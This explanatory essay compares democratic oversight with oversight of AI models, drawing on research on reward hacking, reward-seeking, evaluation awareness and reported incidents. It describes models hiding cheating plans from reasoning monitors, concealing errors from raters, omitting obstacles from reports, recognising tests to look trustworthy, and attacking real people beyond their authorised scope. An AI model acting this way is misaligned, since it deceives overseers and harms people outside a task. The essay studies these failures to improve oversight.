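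Judging only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. If the model forgets to subtract the area under the bath, then makes a second mistake that cancels the first, it gets full marks. Giving feedback on each step could catch both mistakes, but it requires someone to check every line.

Early research found advantages in checking steps. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar numbers of correct answers on school-level problems, but correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder problems and had reward models pick the best of many solutions. The reward model trained on people's ratings of steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one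 trained on final answers. The study tested how well the reward models recognised good solutions, but not how a model would change after long training on either kind of reward.

By 2025, developers were making rapid progress by rewarding models for correct final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained its model to reason using simple rules that checked its answers. It had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but this failed because steps were hard to define and check automatically, and a model could exploit mistakes in the reward model that scored them.

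Developers often call this approach, in which an automated grader scores each answer, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies are still greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning. Developers still use feedback on steps, but it is no longer the obvious way to improve reasoning.

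Reading a model's reasoning steps can still reveal cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model that sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat on coding tests. When the researchers penalised it for writing this, it eventually learned to leave the plan out and kept cheating. The reasoning steps were useful evidence until the researchers made the reward depend on them. Something similar happened to Prat's investors, but the remedy here is easier because developers can read the steps without rewarding or penalising them.

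### Raters who see only part of the work

A human rater may see only part of what a model does and only part of the results. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF does in this situation. In one of its examples, an AI assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose installation succeeds half the time, a success is worth 6, and a failure costs 4 if the error appears in the log. A hidden failure costs 5, because nobody knows to fix it. Not trying is worth 0. If the assistant reports errors, its true value is

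0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1,

and the rater sees exactly that. If it hides them, its true value is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5.

But when an installation fails silently, the rater sees no message and has to guess why. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, the silence seems to be worth −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth

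0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5.

RLHF would therefore favour hiding errors, although reporting them is better. In this invented example, it would favour reporting only if the rater thought that a model that reported no error was hiding one more than 80% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the model gets a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work. They also describe an opposite problem, overjustification, in which the model gives up some real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant might similarly fill the log with details the rater would prefer not to read, because a shorter log would make the rater suspect that the assistant had skipped the work.

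Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is best. The main idea is that, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

Suppose training replaces the best behaviour with the best-looking behaviour. The apparent value goes up and the true value goes down, so the rater must be overestimating the work more, underestimating it less, or both.

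The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, that the developer has unlimited ratings, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. Real training only approximates these conditions. The theorem also doesn't show how bad the result will be, since it covers both a model that slightly overexplains itself and one that hides a serious failure.

Making raters more suspicious is only a partial solution, because it discourages hidden errors but also encourages unnecessary explanations. In tests with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs about missing information into the training. This produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to tell good behaviour from bad. To use this method with people, a developer would first need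 to know what each rater assumes when they see a short log.

### Does a model learn what its grader wants?

Lang and colleagues' proof does not require a model to know that anyone is rating it. Training could make hidden errors more common simply because they led to higher ratings. Prat's managers, by contrast, know what investors will see and choose their bets accordingly. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning can make a model behave more like these managers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

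This is hard to test because a model acting to please its grader usually does the same thing as one acting to help its user. The researchers therefore made these aims conflict. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

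Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on abilities and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that finishing was rewarded, and 9% when it had learned that honesty was.

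The late version sided with the grader against OpenAI's leaders in both cases. It was honest most of the time when it had learned that the grader would reward honesty, so a developer who saw only that case might have thought it trustworthy. In the other case, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents.

Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial preferences, such as whether programmers should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. When users' preferences conflicted with leaders', or either conflicted with an invented European law, the results changed comparatively little across versions. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

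The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models, one to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

These results may not generalise far, because the strength of the trend varied between tasks and the versions of o3 were not the finished product that OpenAI released. The grader was also automated, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn to anticipate human raters in the same way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported trying the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and not finding the effect. This was a course project, and the difference may come from the model or how its developers trained it, but it is some evidence that reward-seeking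 is not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

Researchers are beginning to study which kinds of training encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to hypothesise that more varied training creates one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

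If a developer trains a model 1,000 times on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the developer uses 1,000 different tasks once each, any such trick can earn a reward only once, but learning what the grader rewards can help every time. This is a problem for developers, because varied training is a natural way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, yet it can also encourage the model to learn what the grader rewards.

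### Re-election and training

An election keeps or removes a politician but doesn't change what the politician wants, while training changes the model itself. A developer who consistently gives low scores to rude answers may end up with a politer model, but voters who keep removing rude politicians can only hope that politer candidates run.

Training also selects among things the same model might do, rather than among rival candidates. Suppose an assistant hides errors once in 100 attempts, and each round of training raises the odds that it will do so by 5%, because hidden errors get slightly better ratings. After about 95 rounds, the assistant will hide errors half the time. It needn't have planned this or understood why hiding errors improves its ratings. A rater's small bias can affect a model thousands of times, whereas a voter's might decide one close election in a decade.

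Prat's argument about reputation therefore applies to a model only if the model has learned to seek good grades. Other models may acquire the same bad habit as a pandering expert, but only a reward-seeking model will change the habit just because it learns that the grader's preferences have changed. If developers try to correct a reward-seeking model by penalising it for lying in one kind of task, it may learn only that graders penalise lying there. Højmark and colleagues also worry about models that seek approval for a further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their aims, since those models would have no reason to behave well once graders could no longer affect them.

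Developers' choice of which version of a model to release looks more like an election. Here they can face the same problem as Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's voter at a weight of 40%. A reward-seeking model that recognises a safety test may behave exactly as a trustworthy one would. The test scores then look good, as the extremist's first term did, but the developer can't use them to choose between the models.

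## Whether an agent's trustworthiness can be checked without its own word

An untrustworthy model can give the same assurances about how it will behave after release as a trustworthy one, so a developer who can't tell two models apart by their test scores may not be able to do so by asking them. Voters have the same difficulty with a candidate who promises to be honest, but they rarely have to resolve it alone. Opposition parties look for broken promises, reporters go through expense claims, courts order ministers to hand over documents, and auditors check the accounts.

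### Police patrols and fire alarms

Scholars used to accuse the US Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that these critics had noticed only one kind of oversight. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", Congress relies on citizens and interest groups, giving them procedures for examining an agency's decisions, complaining about them and seeking a remedy.

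Suppose an agency licenses 2,000 pesticides a year, and 20 of the licences are unsafe. Committee staff who read 100 files at random would expect to find one unsafe licence and would spend nearly all their time on sound ones. If the law lets farmworkers challenge a licence in court, workers who fall ill from a pesticide have a reason to find the other unsafe licences. Such alarms also suit politicians. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites Morris Fiorina's point that routine monitoring takes members of Congress a lot of time and wins them little support, whereas alarms make headlines.

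Alarms fail when people don't know what has harmed them or lack the means to complain. A rival manufacturer might also raise a false alarm. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement about how well oversight works. Some scholars assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power to them amounts to giving it up. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Either way, a legislator who hears an alarm must still decide whether the person raising it is knowledgeable and has a reason to tell the truth.

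Some political theorists conclude that competence belongs to the whole system, not to individual voters. Voters who know nothing about pesticides may still remove a government that licensed a dangerous one, provided a doctor notices the illnesses, a newspaper prints the story and the opposition keeps asking about it. This helps explain how democracies might govern themselves tolerably well despite the ignorance that Somin's surveys found.

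The argument can become an excuse, because its defenders can always say that some other part of the system will catch the error. It can be tested only if they say which part. Nobody raises an alarm about a levee that hasn't failed yet, so a town that relies on alarms won't learn that its levee is weak until it floods. The town needs inspections, which are a form of patrol. Alarms may also fail because several newspapers rely on the same official briefing and miss the same story, or because partisan voters ignore any alarm that the other side raises.

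### Patrolling an AI company's records

McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about legislators, but AI companies also rely on both fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight. Users' complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o were a fire alarm, and a company's search of its own records is a police patrol.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a company's search of its own records can miss an incident. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a Claude model could have reached the internet, and in July it disclosed three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems. The search missed one set of records, which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

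Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only three in four incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Claude may also miss the same things as the Claude models it reviews.

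The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered another incident that summer. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test. Investigators then found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. The agents' conduct had left traces on the network, so finding it didn't depend on anything the agents said.

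### What stands in for expertise

A citizen can place a scientist on Anderson's ladder of expertise by looking up degrees and publications. A model has test scores instead, which are harder to interpret. People who pass a medical exam have usually acquired many abilities that the exam doesn't cover, whereas a model may outscore them without having those abilities. A model can also earn a score by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber abilities.

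A model's credentials can also go out of date quickly, because a developer may change the model substantially and keep the same name. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when an update to a government agency's AI system changes it so much that the agency must go through a new public process, as if it had amended a regulation. A hospital could similarly demand new evidence after a large update to a system it had bought.

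### What a model says and what it does

Anderson judged scientists' honesty by warning signs such as conflicts of interest and past fraud. A model isn't paid for its conclusions, but training can still favour reports that win approval over reports that are true. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) imagines an AI agent that has to reconcile two conflicting versions of a program and reports that it kept the newer one. The report alone doesn't show whether it is a true account or a gloss that heads off further questions.

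Lumbroso would make the agent give a reason that somebody else can test. Suppose an agent discards the older of two versions and explains that it still relied on a component that no longer exists. A programmer can check whether it did. The reason also implies that the agent would have kept the older version if only the newer one had relied on the missing component, and the programmer can test that too. An invented reason may fail these checks, while a bare assurance gives the programmer nothing to check. Lumbroso draws the main examples from personal experience of working with AI systems and presents them as illustrations rather than proof that the method works better. A lay rater would also need a programmer to carry out these checks.

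Asking a model whether an action is harmful is a poor guide to whether it will take that action. In AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, though it caused no real-world harm. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

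AISI (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. The technical report on these experiments, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5 but that similar results appeared in other companies' models. Mythos 5 also frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this.

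The model's answers suggest that it could often recognise a harmful action, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its conduct. But anyone who had interviewed it beforehand and trusted its answers would have expected it to behave differently. The original test covered one kind of task and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so it doesn't show how common such a mismatch between answers and conduct is in ordinary use.

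A model can also mislead people by leaving something out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two models that the company released in November 2026 took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

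If an agent is asked to summarize ten years of sales and can't find the file for 2019, it may still return a neat summary that gives the reader no reason to suspect a problem. Lumbroso recommends a convention that every report of finished work must name what the agent did not verify. This might help, but the agent writes that list too, so somebody still has to check it.

### Answering to peers

According to Anderson, a responsible scientist answers critics, shares data and drops claims that others have refuted. A model can answer any objection immediately and at length, so a listener learns very little about its trustworthiness from its readiness to reply. It may also concede a mistake to one user and repeat it to the next. The company that built the model is better placed to answer critics, since it can publish its methods, give outsiders access and correct its claims.

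AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The reason might be better training or greater awareness of being tested. A reader who couldn't assess either analysis could at least learn what they disagreed about.

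Outside tests can also find problems that a company's own account doesn't mention. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI called the model its most aligned to date and found it more likely than an earlier model to stay within its authorised scope. In September 2026, AISI reported that the same model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, because the tests differed. But a buyer who read only OpenAI's account would have had no reason to ask about the kind of task on which the model did worse.

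### Agreement between copies

Anderson's last piece of advice is to accept the consensus of trustworthy experts. Someone might imitate this by having several AI graders vote, but if the graders are copies of one model, they resemble the disciples in Goldman's example who repeat whatever their teacher believes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which happens

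0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

of the time. If the three always agree, the majority is right only as often as one of them would be alone, which is 70% of the time.

When three independent judges, each right 70% of the time, all give the same answer, that answer is right 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93% of the time. Someone who mistakes three identical copies for independent judges will therefore be 93% confident in a verdict that is right only 70% of the time.

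Copies of a real model don't always agree, since their answers involve some chance. Suppose they all give the same answer to half of the questions and err independently on the other half, and each is still right 70% of the time on both halves. A majority vote of three copies would then be right 74.2% of the time. Adding thousands more copies could never raise this above 85%, because they would still all be wrong on 30% of the questions where they share an answer. Graders from different companies may share fewer errors, but they have learned from much of the same text, so a developer shouldn't assume they are independent.

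Disagreement between repeated runs of the same AI is more informative. When runs of Jain and colleagues' AI rater mostly agreed, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 60.5% when they were most divided. A split vote was therefore a useful sign that a person should check the rating, though a unanimous one could still be wrong.

### A track record made under observation

Goldman thought that a novice's best evidence might be a track record, which doesn't depend on the agent's word. But past performance is a poor guide if the agent behaves differently when observed. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The cars passed, but their results didn't show how much they polluted on the road.

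A model that can recognise tests could build up a similarly misleading record. Suppose half of all models never misbehave, the other half misbehave in 20% of tasks, and a developer gives each model 20 tests. A bad model that can't recognise tests has about a 1% chance of passing them all (0.8²⁰), so a model with a clean record is about 99% likely to be good. If the bad models instead recognise 90% of tests and behave well in those, they misbehave in only 2% of tests, and about 67% of them get a clean record (0.98²⁰). A model with a clean record is then only about 60% likely to be good. If the bad models recognise every test and behave well in all of them, a clean record is no evidence that a model is good.

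Newer models seem more aware of tests. In AISI's replays, the newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra too. Models' remarks about being tested are hard to interpret, because a model that mentions a test might have behaved just as well without noticing it, and another might recognise a test without mentioning it.

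Tests are difficult to disguise from AI agents. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent confined to a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning says the situation is simulated. This seems sensible, because the model may be wrong about being in a simulation, and its stated reason may not explain what it did.

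Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. An AI developer can likewise examine samples of real use, but the samples may need to be large. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, a reviewer who examines 500 random tasks has a 39% chance of finding a case. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to examine about 3,000 tasks, and would still have to recognise the misbehaviour.

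### Building distrust into oversight

Reviewers can fail for the same reasons as officials. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Oxford legal scholar Johann Laux starts from research showing that people who oversee AI are often unreliable, because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux argues that institutions should plan for these failures, as democracies do. Democracies limit politicians' terms, divide power and let courts overrule governments, so that they don't have to depend on finding trustworthy people.

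Laux proposes six principles for applying this distrust to people who oversee AI. The principles might work as follows in a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans.

| Laux's principle | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Make staff give reasons for accepting or overruling the system |
| Periodical mandates | Appoint overseers for fixed terms |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide difficult cases |
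| Limited competence of institutions | Keep any one committee from buying, running and reviewing the system |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let patients challenge a decision and obtain redress |
| Transparency | Publish how often the system and its overseers are wrong |

Patients who can challenge a decision can alert overseers to possible errors. Fixed terms for overseers make it harder for a supplier to win them over, though the hospital loses experienced people when their terms end. Collective decisions help only if members make different mistakes. Three radiologists who see the system's verdict before forming their own may make the same mistakes, since Jain and colleagues found that people shown an AI's verdict tend to follow it even when it is wrong.

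*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Laux co-wrote, spreads oversight across several layers. A radiologist corrects a single report, a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand that the developer retrain the system. None of them has to be competent at all three jobs. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A rater who has three minutes to approve a long program is in much the same position.

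### Checking procedure instead of substance

Overseers who can't judge an expert's work often end up checking whether the expert followed the right procedure. Caputo traces this drift in American government to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. Complex problems required expert agencies, but as the agencies' work became more technical, judges, legislators and the public found it harder to follow. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts increasingly checked whether an agency had compiled a record, given reasons and disclosed its information, instead of asking whether its decision was correct.

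The procedures themselves then became hard to follow. Caputo describes a recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years and changed one number. The agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. A citizen can confirm that the agency invited comments, but this is weak evidence that it chose the right limit.

Rubrics could also push raters toward judging what is easy to check. Raters can more easily check whether a legal answer cites three cases than whether those cases support its conclusion.

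Caputo argues that AI could help reverse the drift by making substance easier to check. A judge could use it to search the whole record, explain technical passages and identify the assumptions the agency's conclusion depends on. Where agencies use AI themselves, Caputo proposes "deference to audit". Courts would check that an agency had audited its AI system for quality, fairness and accuracy, and would no longer defer to the agency's expertise.

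Cheaper checking would help, but a judge who can't follow the science may not notice when the AI system has missed the crucial assumption. If the agency and the court use copies of the same model, both copies may miss it. Courts might also check only that an audit took place. Caputo accepts that the proposal rests partly on procedure, but expects it to cost less overall because agencies can reuse one audit across many decisions.

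### Outside audits and reading a model's internal activity

Anthropic's fourth incident shows that an outside audit can help before the auditor has read anything, because the company has to gather its records for someone else. But auditors of AI often need the cooperation of the companies they examine. In 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration, so a company that disliked the results could presumably withdraw. Auditors also make mistakes. In its July test, AISI deliberately left internet access on, which allowed the models to reach real people. This was its standard practice at the time, and it has since changed it.

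Most audits examine what a model writes and does, while interpretability researchers try to understand the calculations inside it. Unlike a written explanation, a model's internal activity isn't produced for a reader, so studying it might be the closest we can get to checking honesty directly. The need for this has grown as some models' written reasoning has become less useful. eWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, even though OpenAI's evaluations found the model better behaved.

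Caputo suggests that advances in interpretability and related fields may eventually let people verify decisions in ways that are impossible with human officials, but treats this as more speculative than the rest of the proposal. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. Some tools translate parts of its internal activity into text, but the translation may be wrong or leave out something important.

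A lay judge could read such a translation of a model's internal activity but would have to trust whoever produced it. Developers could also make the translations unreliable by training the model to make them look harmless. The model might then learn internal activity that the translation tool misreads, much as the model in Baker's experiment learned to leave its cheating out of its written reasoning.

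### Measuring a judge's reliability

To check whether a tool translates a model's internal activity correctly, researchers need another way of knowing what the activity represents, which is what the tool is supposed to tell them. *Does this democracy work?* (Williams, 2025) describes the same circularity in arguments for democracy. Chemists need an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature of water, but they need to know that temperature to check the thermometer. Similarly, someone who defends elections as a way of reaching correct decisions has to know that an election was reliable to conclude that its decision was correct, but has to know that the decision was correct to check the election.

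Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only if voters do better than chance. Williams points out that a little deception could push voters from just above chance to just below it, and it would be very hard to tell whether this had happened.

One way to escape the circle is to define the temperature as whatever the thermometer reads. Developers do something similar when they treat raters' preferences as the definition of a good answer. This is reasonable for a chatbot's tone if the developer only wants to please the raters. But whether a dose of medicine is safe doesn't depend on what raters prefer.

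Williams recommends the approach that philosophers of science usually favour, testing instruments and results against one another without assuming that any of them is correct. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. When two gave different readings at the same temperature, he knew they couldn't both be right, even though he had no other way of knowing the true temperature.

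Disagreement between two raters puts a lower limit on their average error rate. If they give different answers to 10% of yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be far higher, because both may be wrong on any number of the questions where they agree.

Finding those shared errors requires a standard that doesn't come from the raters. Sometimes a later result provides one, as an eclipse does for an astronomer's prediction. Researchers can also create cases whose answers they already know. Højmark and colleagues trained models with known aims to check that their method could identify those aims, and AISI has used an "auditing game" to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. A developer could test raters by planting bugs in some of the programs they judge.

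Planting bugs tests how well raters find the kinds of bug that somebody thought to plant, and the bugs a model produces may be harder to spot. The method also works only when the developer knows what counts as a fault. A developer knows that a bug planted in a program is a fault, but must decide which answers are politically biased before planting a biased one.
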